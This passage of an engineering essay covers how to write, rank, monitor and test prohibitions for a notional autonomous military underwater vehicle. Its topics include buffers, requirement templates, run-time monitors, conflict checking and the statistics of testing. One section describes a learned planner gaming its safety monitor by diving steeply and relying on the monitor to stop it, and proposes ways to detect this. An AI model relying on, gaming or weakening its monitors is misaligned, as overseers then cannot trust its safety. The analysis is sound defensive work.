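- **Ground risk buffer:** the ground around that margin. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, its crew starts emergency procedures, which may include ending the flight, and it should come down within this buffer.
- **Adjacent area:** where the drone might crash if it flew away out of control.

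The required strength of containment is low, medium or high, depending partly on how many people are in the adjacent area and whether a crowd has gathered outdoors within a kilometer of the permitted volume. An earlier EASA condition, in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), similarly required evidence that the probability of leaving the permitted volume was acceptable given the risk outside it.

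The notional vehicle could do the same by steering back as soon as it leaves its operating area and treating the 770-meter line as an emergency boundary. A drone that cuts its engine soon reaches the ground, but an underwater vehicle that stops can drift for hours, so after crossing that line it has to actively turn away from the border.

### Who may choose the numbers

Engineers can measure a vehicle's drift, delay and turning radius, but no measurement can determine how often it should be allowed to cross a border by mistake. Reducing the multiple from three to two shortens the buffer by only 200 meters, but it makes a position error larger than the buffer about 17 times as likely.

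Fasano and Silva make the program manager responsible for accepting risk and engineers responsible for implementing and verifying the limits. For the border, the commander who issued the restraint should also approve the multiple, because the commander knows what political consequences a crossing would have.

The cost ratio in the abort rule needs similar care when someone else would bear the loss. A vehicle's owner might count the $3 million repair of a severed cable but not the harm to the people who lost their connections. EASA excludes damage to critical infrastructure from its drone method because it is hard to quantify and countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. Such damage needs a separate assessment with the organizations responsible for the infrastructure, which here would include the cable's owner.

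The European rules also separate the people who propose a safeguard from those who approve it. For low assurance, applicants can declare that they meet the standard. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence. For high assurance, the authority or a body it designates must verify the result. A naval program could likewise have its multiples and cost ratios approved by someone whose performance does not depend on finishing the survey.

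## How prohibitions from different sources are worded and reconciled

Once someone has approved a number such as the 770-meter buffer, an engineer has to write it into a requirement. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), has a rule against using the word "not" in requirements. According to the guide, "not" implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. The guide would replace "shall not fail" with an availability of at least 95 percent, and "shall not contain mercury" with a limit on the exposure of people near the system to mercury.

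Removing the word "not" doesn't solve the problem by itself. "The vehicle shall stay west of the border" means the same as "the vehicle shall not cross the border" and is just as hard to verify. The guide's replacements are easier to test because they contain numbers, but they are weaker requirements. A system can fail and still be available 95 percent of the time, or contain mercury and still meet the exposure limit.

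For the border, the equivalent would be an accepted rate of accidental crossings, such as one in 740 approaches. Testers need this rate, but it shouldn't become the planner's instruction, because the planner could then treat an occasional crossing as acceptable. The software can still be banned from ever commanding a crossing, while the rate covers crossings caused by currents and sensor errors.

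INCOSE allows "not" in requirements that can be verified unambiguously, such as "shall not be red" with the shades of red defined. A prohibition can usually meet that test if it specifies the actor, the act, the condition and a measurable limit. INCOSE also warns against vague words such as "appropriate" and escape clauses such as "where possible", which are as much a problem in prohibitions as in other requirements.

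### Restating a ban as a trigger and a response

Another option is to state what the system must do when the unwanted event begins. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, published in 2009, give five sentence templates that they developed at the engine maker Rolls-Royce. Here they are with examples for the notional vehicle:

| Type | Template | Example |
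| --- | --- | --- |
| Always active | The [system] shall ... | The vehicle shall stay at least 20 meters above the seabed |
| Event | When ..., the [system] shall ... | When day 26 ends, the planner shall start the return trip |
| State | While ..., the [system] shall ... | While the vehicle is within half a nautical mile of the charted cable, the planner shall keep the equipment release locked |
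| Unwanted event | If ..., then the [system] shall ... | If the altitude reading stays invalid for 20 seconds, then the planner shall command a climb to a depth of 100 meters |
| Optional feature | Where ..., the [system] shall ... | Where the vehicle carries a torpedo, the monitor shall block any launch without a valid authorization |

Writers can combine the templates. For thrust reversers, Mavin and colleagues use one requirement to enable the reversers on the ground and another to block them if someone commands reverse thrust in flight. Together the requirements cover both states, but they wouldn't have prevented the wet-runway accident, in which the software misidentified the aircraft's state.

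In a small trial, the team tested the templates on one section of the European certification rules for aircraft engines. It counted eight kinds of problem, including ambiguity and untestable wording, and five of them disappeared in the rewritten version. The rewritten version still uses "shall not". One requirement is that the control system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations". Templates improve sentence structure, but engineers still have to supply the numbers that define words like "unacceptable".

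### One prohibition in six versions

The ban on descending with an invalid altitude reading might have started as a much worse sentence:

1. **"The vehicle shall not dive dangerously, as far as possible."** Nobody has defined "dangerously", and the last phrase excuses almost anything.
2. **"The planner shall not command a dangerous descent."** This names the actor and the act. A vehicle that sinks because of a leak has not broken the rule.
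3. **"The planner shall not command descent while the altitude reading is invalid."** This is the version from the hazard analysis, with a condition the vehicle can check.
4. **"The planner shall not command a descent below 100 meters while the altitude reading is invalid."** Suppose the Doppler log can detect the seabed only within 200 meters. At the surface, over 250 meters of water, it has no echo, so the third version would stop the vehicle from ever diving. A depth of 100 meters is safe anywhere in the operating area.
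5. **The same sentence, with "invalid" defined.** A reading is invalid if it is more than 2 seconds old or differs by more than 10 meters from a second sensor's estimate.
6. **"If the planner commands a descent below 100 meters while the altitude reading is invalid, then the monitor shall block the command."** This adds a response, and a second program to carry it out.

Engineers can also write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

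G (descent below 100 m commanded → altitude valid)

G stands for "globally", or at every moment, and the arrow means "if ... then". In words, at every moment of the mission, if the planner is commanding a descent below 100 meters, then the altitude reading is valid at that moment. The abort criterion needs a time limit as well:

G (altitude invalid for the last 20 s → F≤2 s climb commanded)

F≤2 s means "at some moment in the next 2 seconds".

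The formula also helps with INCOSE's objection about finite time. If the monitor is short and hand-written, engineers can use software to check every state it can reach. Such a proof covers missions of any length, but it doesn't show that a reading the monitor accepts as valid is correct.

### Three prohibitions that leave no way out

Mavin and colleagues left conflicting requirements out of their study, but conflicts are likely when lawyers, commanders and safety engineers write prohibitions separately. Suppose each has contributed one:

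- **Legal review:** The vehicle shall not travel submerged in the territorial sea of another state without that state's consent.
- **Mission analysis:** The vehicle shall not surface within 5 nautical miles of a detected ship, because its crew might see it.
- **Hazard analysis:** The vehicle shall not surface within 500 meters of a detected ship.

Two locations and three distances to the nearest ship give six combinations:

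| Location | Nearest ship | Surface? | Stay submerged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International waters | Beyond 5 nautical miles | Yes | Yes |
| International waters | Between 500 meters and 5 nautical miles | No (mission) | Yes |
| International waters | Within 500 meters | No (mission, safety) | Yes |
| Foreign territorial sea | Beyond 5 nautical miles | Yes | No (law) |
| Foreign territorial sea | Between 500 meters and 5 nautical miles | No (mission) | No (law) |
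| Foreign territorial sea | Within 500 meters | No (mission, safety) | No (law) |

No action is permitted in the last two rows. In the first of these, the commander can give up secrecy, because it is a policy limit and the rule on surfacing is law. The vehicle then surfaces, even though someone may see it. In the last row, giving up secrecy doesn't help, because surfacing could cause a collision.

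The legal rule is worded as a ban, but in effect it requires the vehicle to surface. A vehicle cannot obey both rules when one requires an action that the other forbids. Bans on using force don't conflict with each other in this way, since a vehicle that holds its fire obeys all of them.

INCOSE classes a requirement as infeasible if it conflicts with another and the system cannot satisfy both at once. The program therefore has to settle the conflict before departure, and can do so in three ways.

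One option is to avoid the situation earlier, and the buffer already makes a crossing unlikely. If one approach in 740 ended in a crossing and a ship were overhead 1 percent of the time, the dead end would occur on about one approach in 74,000. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the two events as independent, when the vehicle may have crossed the border to avoid a ship.

**Rank the rules.** If preventing a collision ranks above the duty to surface, the vehicle stays submerged while the ship is overhead.

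The requirements should include a least bad fallback that a lawyer has approved in advance. The vehicle could head for the border submerged and surface as soon as the ship is more than 500 meters away. A ship moving at 10 knots crosses a circle of that radius in about three minutes, so the vehicle would break the legal rule only briefly.

### Ranked rule sets

Engineers of self-driving cars have developed more detailed ways to rank rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method used at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time the car spends above it. A rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority, though some may rank equally and others may not be ranked against each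 other.

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. A car may cross a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

The same method can be applied to the notional vehicle. Suppose it is 800 meters inside the foreign territorial sea, about nine minutes from the border, with a ship overhead. The collision risks here are invented, and the times ignore the climb:

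| Option | Risk of collision | Time submerged in foreign waters | Time on the surface near the ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface at once | 1 in 20 | 0 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Surface when the ship has passed | 0 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Leave submerged | 0 | 9 minutes | 0 minutes |

If safety ranks first, law second and secrecy third, the vehicle surfaces after the ship has passed. If secrecy ranks above law, it leaves without surfacing. If law ranks first, it surfaces at once and may hit the ship.

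If a rulebook doesn't rank law and secrecy against each other, either of the last two options is acceptable. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because developers can leave open the details they don't care about. For the naval vehicle, however, it would let the software choose between breaking the law and revealing the mission, so its rulebook should rank those two rules.

A strict ranking can also give too much weight to tiny differences. If leaving while submerged reduced the collision risk by one in a million, the ranking would require it, no matter how long the vehicle broke the law. Engineers can prevent this by treating all collision risks below a set level as equal.

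*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, presents its rankings of rules only as baselines, because different driving situations need different ones. It includes an algorithm that swaps the priority of groups of rules to make the ranking agree better with human preferences. This could help with choices such as comfort against speed, but it would be a poor way to decide whether law outranks secrecy, because operators' preferences don't determine what is lawful. Censi and colleagues say that national regulation, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities for cars.

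### What automated checks have found

A table can cover three rules, but not a full set. If a program turned all 565 of the CNA team's risk questions into "shall" statements, it would have 159,330 pairs and about 30 million groups of three to compare.

Software can search for conflicts instead. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for SLEEC rules, the "unless" rules that specialists in law, ethics and other fields write with engineers. The tool translates the rules into logic and looks for a situation in which one rule requires a response that the others block.

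*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later version of the tool, gives an example with a care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency services when a smoke alarm sounds. Another forbids the call when a person has fallen and does not consent to it. The rules work well separately but conflict if both situations occur at once.

Timing can also create a conflict. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening them for the next 30 minutes, which is all the time left.

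The team checked 233 rules for nine systems, including a forest-protection drone, a factory robot and a system that monitors drivers' attention. The check took less than a minute per system and found:

- no rules that conflicted in every situation;
- 20 conflicts that arose only in particular situations;
- 8 redundant rules;
- 2 cases in which the rules prevented a system from doing its job;
- 38 gaps, in which a system could obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

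People had already reviewed all these rules by hand, which probably explains why there were no permanent conflicts. The 20 remaining conflicts were hard to spot. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system could measure. Most changes made to fix problems added a rule (60 percent) or refined one (23 percent), so fixing them tends to lengthen the rule set.

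The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a total of 62 issues, while Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 for the same number of rules. Some of the paper's coauthors also wrote the rules, although they did not develop the tool. None of the systems was military or worked underwater, and the tool doesn't check for every type of conflict. Still, it found real problems that careful readers had missed, which is a good reason to run a similar check on a vehicle's prohibitions.

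Consistent rules can still be incomplete. The tool finds gaps only by testing the rules against a human-written list of undesirable behaviors. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) similarly points out that completeness is meaningful only relative to something else, such as the results of a hazard analysis.

### Whether a prohibition can hold "under any conditions"

Emergencies are a hard test of the phrase "under any conditions", which Fasano and Silva use in their definition of a negative requirement.

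Suppose the notional vehicle starts to leak and the nearest sheltered water is across the border. By custom, a ship in distress may take refuge in foreign waters, mainly to save the people aboard. An uncrewed vehicle has a weak claim to that exception, and its commander may prefer to lose the vehicle, so the ban on entry can hold even in an emergency.

Suppose the hydrophones pick up the emergency beacon of a crashed aircraft. Reporting it promptly could save lives, but the vehicle would have to surface within sight of ships. Few commanders would want the secrecy rule to prevent the report, so the rule needs an exception: "unless the vehicle has detected an aircraft's emergency beacon". An opponent could play a recording of a beacon to make the vehicle surface, and the commander has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

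An exception has to be measurable, like the prohibition itself. Once the text includes every exception the commander accepts, the software can apply the prohibition under all conditions. If someone discovers another exception later, a person with authority should change the text or grant a waiver, which suspends the prohibition for a particular mission.

### The record behind each prohibition

Engineers can't judge a proposed change or waiver unless they know why the prohibition exists. LaSPACE's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a training module for space engineers, recommends recording a reason and a preliminary method of verification with each requirement. A prohibition should also have a named owner, a rule on who may waive it, and a list of events that trigger a review. For the ban on descending, the record might look like this:

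| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Text | The planner shall not command a descent below 100 meters while the altitude reading is invalid |
| Definition | "Invalid" means more than 2 seconds old, or more than 10 meters from a second sensor's estimate |
| Source | Hazard analysis: the vehicle comes too close to the seabed (H-1); scenario in which the planner uses an old altitude |
| Reason | The planner could steer the vehicle into the seabed or the cable. The shallowest water in the area is 150 meters deep, so 100 meters leaves a margin of 50 |
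| Owner | The program's lead safety engineer |
| Who may waive it | The program manager, in writing, before departure; nobody during a dive |
| Test | Feed the planner missing, old and false altitude readings, and confirm that no forbidden command reaches the autopilot |
| Triggers for review | An operating area shallower than 150 meters, a different altitude sensor, a new way to falsify readings, or an accident or near miss |

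The reason matters most when circumstances change. If planners sent the vehicle to an area 80 meters deep, the text would still look sensible, but it would permit a blind descent to the bottom. Someone reading the record would see that the 100-meter figure depends on the depth of the original area.

Fasano and Silva call prohibitions both "invariant" and "dynamic life-cycle artifacts", and both descriptions fit the record. After the planner is retrained, testers have to repeat the test because the vehicle might choose its actions differently. The prohibition stays the same because retraining doesn't change the depth of the sea or the cost of a severed cable.

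A new law, threat or order can undermine the reason for a prohibition. If a treaty changed the rule on surfacing, the legal prohibition would need new text. If an opponent learned to falsify both altitude sensors together, the definition of "invalid" would no longer protect the vehicle. If the commander no longer cared about secrecy, the ban on surfacing near ships would restrict the vehicle needlessly. If engineers record the source of each prohibition, they can quickly find the ones a change affects.

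Adding a prohibition means checking the whole set again, not just the new text. Censi and colleagues show that adding a rule at the bottom of a ranking preserves every existing preference between outcomes, while adding one higher up may reverse some of them. A new legal prohibition will usually belong near the top, where it may have this effect.

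## How a vehicle applies a prohibition without an operator, and how that is tested

A written prohibition takes effect under water only when an onboard program compares it with what the vehicle is about to do. On the notional vehicle, the run-time monitor checks the planner's commands this way, and only those that pass reach the autopilot.

Suppose the vehicle is at a depth of 100 meters, in 270 meters of water, and the planner wants to start a survey line:

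| Time | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The planner proposes a descent to 230 meters, which is 40 meters above the seabed | The monitor finds a valid altitude, enough height, a position outside every buffer and a task on the approved list, so it passes the command to the autopilot |
| 300 s | At 180 meters, the Doppler log loses its echo | The descent continues because the last reading is still fresh |
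| 302 s | The last reading is now too old, so the altitude is invalid | The monitor blocks the descent, and the autopilot holds its depth |
| 322 s | The altitude has been invalid for 20 seconds | The planner should command a climb to 100 meters |
| 324 s | The planner has not commanded the climb | A small recovery program takes over and commands it |

The monitor approved this descent and had to stop it five minutes later, so it must keep checking a command while the autopilot carries it out. After the monitor stopped the descent, the vehicle still had to climb because the seabed ahead might rise.

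### The sidecar and older designs

Fasano and Silva call their monitor a "sidecar". It runs in its own software container, a package that holds an application and the files it needs, next to the container with the mission software. Ideally, a different organization builds or certifies it. An acquisition program could give the sidecar its own line in the contract or hire a second contractor, so that the company paid for mission performance can't loosen limits that get in its way. The program manager would certify the limits, and testers would judge mission performance separately.

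Engineers have paired complex software with a simple safety controller for decades. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design, in which a complex controller operates the system and a simple one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, does little more than keep it safe. A switch hands control to the simple controller while it can still recover the system. The notional vehicle's buffers and time limits allow for such a recovery by leaving room to turn or climb.

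Drone makers can follow a published standard for such designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to showing during design that a complex function is safe. Its appendixes include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts the flight control of an uncrewed aircraft.

### What a monitor can enforce

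In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. The monitor can enforce only rules that forbid a "bad thing", and it must be able to recognize a violation from what the program has done so far. It can't make a good thing happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't guarantee service because the seller may do nothing.

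Some of the notional vehicle's prohibitions fit this description better than others:

| Prohibition | Is blocking commands enough? |
| --- | --- |
| The planner shall not command a descent below 100 meters while the altitude reading is invalid | Yes |
| The vehicle shall not change its limits because of an unauthenticated message | Yes |
| The vehicle shall not enter the territorial sea of another state without authorization | No, because a current can carry it across |
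| The vehicle shall not remain in the operating area after day 26 | No, because it breaks the rule by doing nothing |

The day-26 limit resembles a rule Schneider discusses, that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Although the rule is a prohibition, a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The notional vehicle therefore needs a recovery program that can start the trip home, as well as a monitor that can refuse commands.

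A monitor also cannot check some secrecy rules, because it records only the track the vehicle takes, and these rules depend on how the vehicle would have moved in other circumstances. Suppose a commander orders that the vehicle's movements shall not reveal which object on the seabed it is investigating. No single track breaks that rule by itself, because an observer learns something only if the vehicle would have moved differently when investigating another object. Planners could substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as a fixed survey pattern.

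Schneider shows that if one monitor enforces the legal limits and another the safety limits, together they enforce both. Lawyers and safety engineers could then approve separate programs. Combining monitors doesn't prevent the earlier dead end in which surfacing and staying submerged were both forbidden. Schneider's model counts halting as compliance, but a submerged vehicle that halts will still either stay submerged or surface.

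### When one fault defeats both programs

Schneider's monitor must also be able to stop the program, be protected from the program's interference, and have correct and complete information about what the program is doing.

Complete information is hard to get because the planner could make the vehicle go down in several ways, such as commanding a greater depth, pointing the nose down or taking on ballast water. A monitor that checks only depth commands would miss the other two. Engineers have to find every route from the planner to the fins, propeller and ballast, and make each one pass through the monitor.

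The information also has to be correct. As the fault-tree example showed, a monitor that reads the same Doppler log as the planner can fail along with it, even if a second contractor builds the monitor.

Fasano and Silva write that the sidecar's independence "does not imply a separate physical system" and that organizational, contractual or authority separation can suffice. That may be enough to stop a contractor from trading safety for performance, which is their main concern. A second team that doesn't share the first team's misunderstandings may also help. But these kinds of separation don't protect against hardware faults. Containers on one computer also normally share the core of its operating system, so a crash there stops both the planner and the monitor, and a planner that uses up the memory can slow the monitor until its checks come too late.

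Suppose the planner proposes a forbidden action on one mission in 10, and a monitor on a separate computer fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a forbidden action gets through on one mission in 10,000. But if the two programs share a computer, some faults may affect both. If one in 20 of the faults that make the planner propose a forbidden action also stalls the monitor, a forbidden action gets through on about one mission in 200, even if a different team wrote the monitor.

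ASTM's F3269 standard sets a more demanding test, requiring the parts of a run-time assurance system to meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. For the notional vehicle, that assessment would probably support running the monitor on a small separate processor, with its own power supply and a different source of altitude data. The autopilot should accept only commands that the monitor has approved, and should start the climb by itself if the monitor stops sending signals.

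Separate equipment lowers the risk but does not remove it. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and the backup both failed in poor weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a run-time monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that can take control of a fighter from its pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

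Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to under 4,400 feet before its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

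The designers ranked three rules:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger, for example by exceeding what either can withstand.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, fight and keep formation, and act only when necessary to prevent a collision.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Putting collision prevention last in a collision avoidance system makes sense because trained pilots already avoid the ground almost all the time and can switch the system off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

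The developers had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit, to find out what they would count as a false alarm. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it still works. The notional vehicle's seven-second margin on a steep slope is similar.

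A version for light aircraft shows how hard it can be to satisfy both of the lower rules. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) tested NASA software in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented the collision in 98.5 percent of them. But when the researchers ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it activated unnecessarily in over 30 percent of them, especially near airports, so the protection rate alone overstates how ready the software is for use.

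The notional vehicle should keep the first rule in place but probably reverse the order of the other two, because it has no pilot to avoid the seabed when the monitor doesn't intervene, and its planner must not be able to switch the monitor off. Needless interventions still reduce survey time, so engineers should count them in every test.

The fighter's record is also less reassuring for a submerged vehicle than for another aircraft. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map. The notional vehicle has no satellite signal at depth, and its task is to make the map that such a system would need.

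### A fallback that did harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

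Pulling over was the taxi's safe state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that it does not have to be the least risky option available. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software had failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own location wrong. It treated the crash as a side impact and kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

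Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this accident resembles the one over the hollow in the seabed. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The taxi stopped early because a wheel was slipping, not because it had recognized her. Without the slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving.

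Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He thinks a vehicle should not move after a collision until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, and that a short wait for remote help is worth the disruption.

The notional vehicle could make a similar mistake. Suppose it strikes the bottom near the cable and a loop of cable catches on a fin. Its abort criterion calls for a climb to 100 meters, so the recovery program runs the propeller and pulls on the cable, and nobody on shore can tell it to wait.

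The fallback therefore needs its own prohibition: after an unexplained contact, the vehicle shall not run its propeller until it has confirmed that it is floating free. A slightly buoyant vehicle can check this by stopping the propeller for a minute and seeing whether the depth reading falls. If it doesn't rise, it should stay where it is and send an acoustic distress signal, even though the owner may lose the vehicle. The monitor must apply this rule to the recovery program as well as to the planner.

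### Testing for something that should never happen

Fasano and Silva want testers to show that forbidden behavior does not occur across a range of conditions. They recommend scenario tests, stress tests, fault injection and simulation. For the notional vehicle, the main methods might work like this:

- **Scenarios:** Testers create a situation in which a prohibition matters, such as a survey line along the eastern edge with a current running toward the border.
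- **Fault injection:** They break something on purpose. They might freeze the altitude reading, fill the computer's memory or shut down the monitor during a descent, and then check that the vehicle climbs.
- **Simulation:** They repeat the scenarios thousands of times with different slopes, currents and sensor errors.
- **Formal proof:** They prove that the monitor can never pass a forbidden command as long as its inputs are right.

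Testers should also replace the planner with a program that constantly proposes forbidden actions. A good planner rarely proposes one, so most ordinary missions barely test whether the monitor would block one.

The first three methods cover only the cases that testers run, and how much a run of clean trials shows depends on their number. If the chance of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

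(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

95 percent upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

To show that a violation happens in fewer than one trial in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without one. The table assumes that a trial at sea takes one 12-hour dive, and that a simulated trial takes one minute on one of 100 computers:

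| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at sea with one vehicle | Time in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 740 | 2,220 | 3 years | 22 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 41 years | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4,100 years | 3 weeks |

Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests, because the rule assumes trials are independent and representative of real use.

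This assumption is the weak point of simulation. If the simulated Doppler log never loses its echo on a steep slope, 3 million clean runs give no information about the accident over the hollow. Repeating one slope 1,000 times with trivial changes is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Trials at sea are too few to establish a low rate, but they can show whether the simulator's currents, echoes and drift match the real ones.

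The rule is also hard for a vehicle to pass. A vehicle with a true rate of one border crossing in 740 approaches would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 2,220 trials without a crossing. Even with a rate 10 times lower, it would fail about a quarter of the time, so developers have to build in a wide margin. If there is one violation, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the one-in-10,000 claim. In practice, engineers would fix the cause and restart the count, since the earlier trials tested a different version.

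### Testing a learned planner with its monitor

A proof about the monitor holds regardless of how a learned planner chooses its actions, but the planner can affect how often the vehicle relies on that proof.

Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trusted Auto GCAS too much might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. A planner could similarly learn to rely on the monitor if developers train it with the monitor running. If training rewards the planner for finishing survey lines quickly and does not penalize blocked commands, it may learn to dive steeply toward the seabed every time, because the monitor always stops it at 20 meters.

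A planner may come to rely on the monitor to block prohibited commands. Developers can discourage this by penalizing blocked commands during training. Testers can look for it by running the planner in simulation with the monitor switched off, and by recording how many commands the monitor blocks on each mission. If retraining raises that number from two to 20, the vehicle depends on the monitor 10 times as often, even if it has still broken no prohibition.

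## What the prohibitions replace in human judgment, and what they do not

Even a monitor that passes all its tests only compares the vehicle's actions with limits that people wrote earlier. An operator in contact with the vehicle could do more than that. They could:

- notice an event, including one that nobody told them to look for;
- interpret what it means;
- weigh one harm or goal against another;
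- make an exception when a rule would defeat its own purpose;
- refuse an order that they think is wrong;
- answer for the result afterwards.

Fasano and Silva write that the sidecar represents "delegated human judgment", a description that fits some of these functions better than others. When people write a prohibition, they do part of the operator's work in advance and leave part of it to the software, but some of it goes undone.

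### What happens to each function

| Prohibition | People do this before departure | Software does this during the mission | Nobody does this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out of the foreign territorial sea | Interpret where the border runs, weigh the survey against a protest, write exceptions | Notice that the border is near | Make an exception that planners did not foresee |
| Release no equipment near the cable | Interpret which infrastructure counts as sensitive | Notice that the charted cable is near | Notice an uncharted cable and treat it the same way |
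| Climb if the altitude reading stays invalid | Weigh a needless abort against a lost vehicle | Notice the fault and interpret it | Recognize from experience that a fault is harmless |
| Use no force without a valid authorization | Choose the targets, weigh the expected harm, refuse to authorize an attack | Notice contacts and interpret them | Refuse an attack that has a valid authorization |

The border ban loses the least human judgment. A captain would also mostly compare the ship's position with a chart, and the commander can weigh the political consequences of a crossing better at a desk than at sea. But suppose the vehicle is on the surface near the border and a coast guard crew radios it to move a mile east, across the border, to clear the way for a rescue. A captain would probably agree, but the vehicle would stay where it is because nobody wrote that exception.

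In the cable example, the prohibitions do not replace an operator's ability to notice what the chart omits. An operator watching the sonar images might see a second, uncharted cable and keep equipment away from it too. The vehicle would record that cable without recognizing it, and analysts might find it in the data weeks later. The 20-meter minimum height would still keep the vehicle from hitting the cable, but an object the vehicle releases could hit it. Engineers could add software that recognizes cables, but that software would be a learned program and might miss one.

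The abort criterion arguably improves on an operator's judgment. Its threshold comes from a comparison of losses that someone made calmly and others could check. A tired operator who is behind schedule might take a risk that the commander would have rejected. But an operator who had seen the Doppler log fail briefly over soft mud on earlier missions might know to wait. Engineers can add that knowledge to the criterion only after someone tells them about it.

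Of the prohibitions, limits on engagement authority leave out the most human judgment. The default ban on force prevents the vehicle from carrying out any unauthorized attack. A person can also refuse an authorized attack, for example because the target is already sinking and its crew is in the water. A lawyer or an officer can still refuse to approve the mission before departure, but they would do so without having seen the ship or its crew.

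In all four cases, the people who approved the limit answer for the result. A written record with a named owner can make it easier to hold them accountable than to question an operator about a decision made in seconds. This works only if they understood what they were approving.

### The case for judging in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt works out in some detail what such an approval would involve. Devitt starts from advance care directives, in which patients state which medical treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that people can't supervise because the systems act too fast, or too slowly for anyone to pay attention throughout.

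The notional vehicle is so slow that an operator who watched it for 30 days would see almost nothing happen, and would probably be inattentive when something did. Devitt would have the commander rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed that suits human attention. At 720 times normal speed, the 30-day mission would take an hour. The commander could slow the simulation down whenever the vehicle had to make a choice, and change the vehicle's limits if the choice was wrong.

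A team that includes legal, technical and operational experts would help with the rehearsals. The resulting document would cover:

- the vehicle's abilities and weaknesses;
- the conditions and types of mission it is approved for;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for each function;
- the records the vehicle must keep.

Devitt expects this planning to cover what a system will not do as much as what it will do, so many of the entries would be prohibitions.

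Devitt also sets conditions on the commander's responsibility. A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had only one short conversation about it or received misleading information. Similarly, a commander who saw only part of the relevant evidence, or who treated the process as a formality, can't bear full moral responsibility for what the vehicle does. This requires more than signing a requirements baseline. The notional vehicle's commander would need to have seen simulated missions go wrong, including some that went wrong because of a prohibition.

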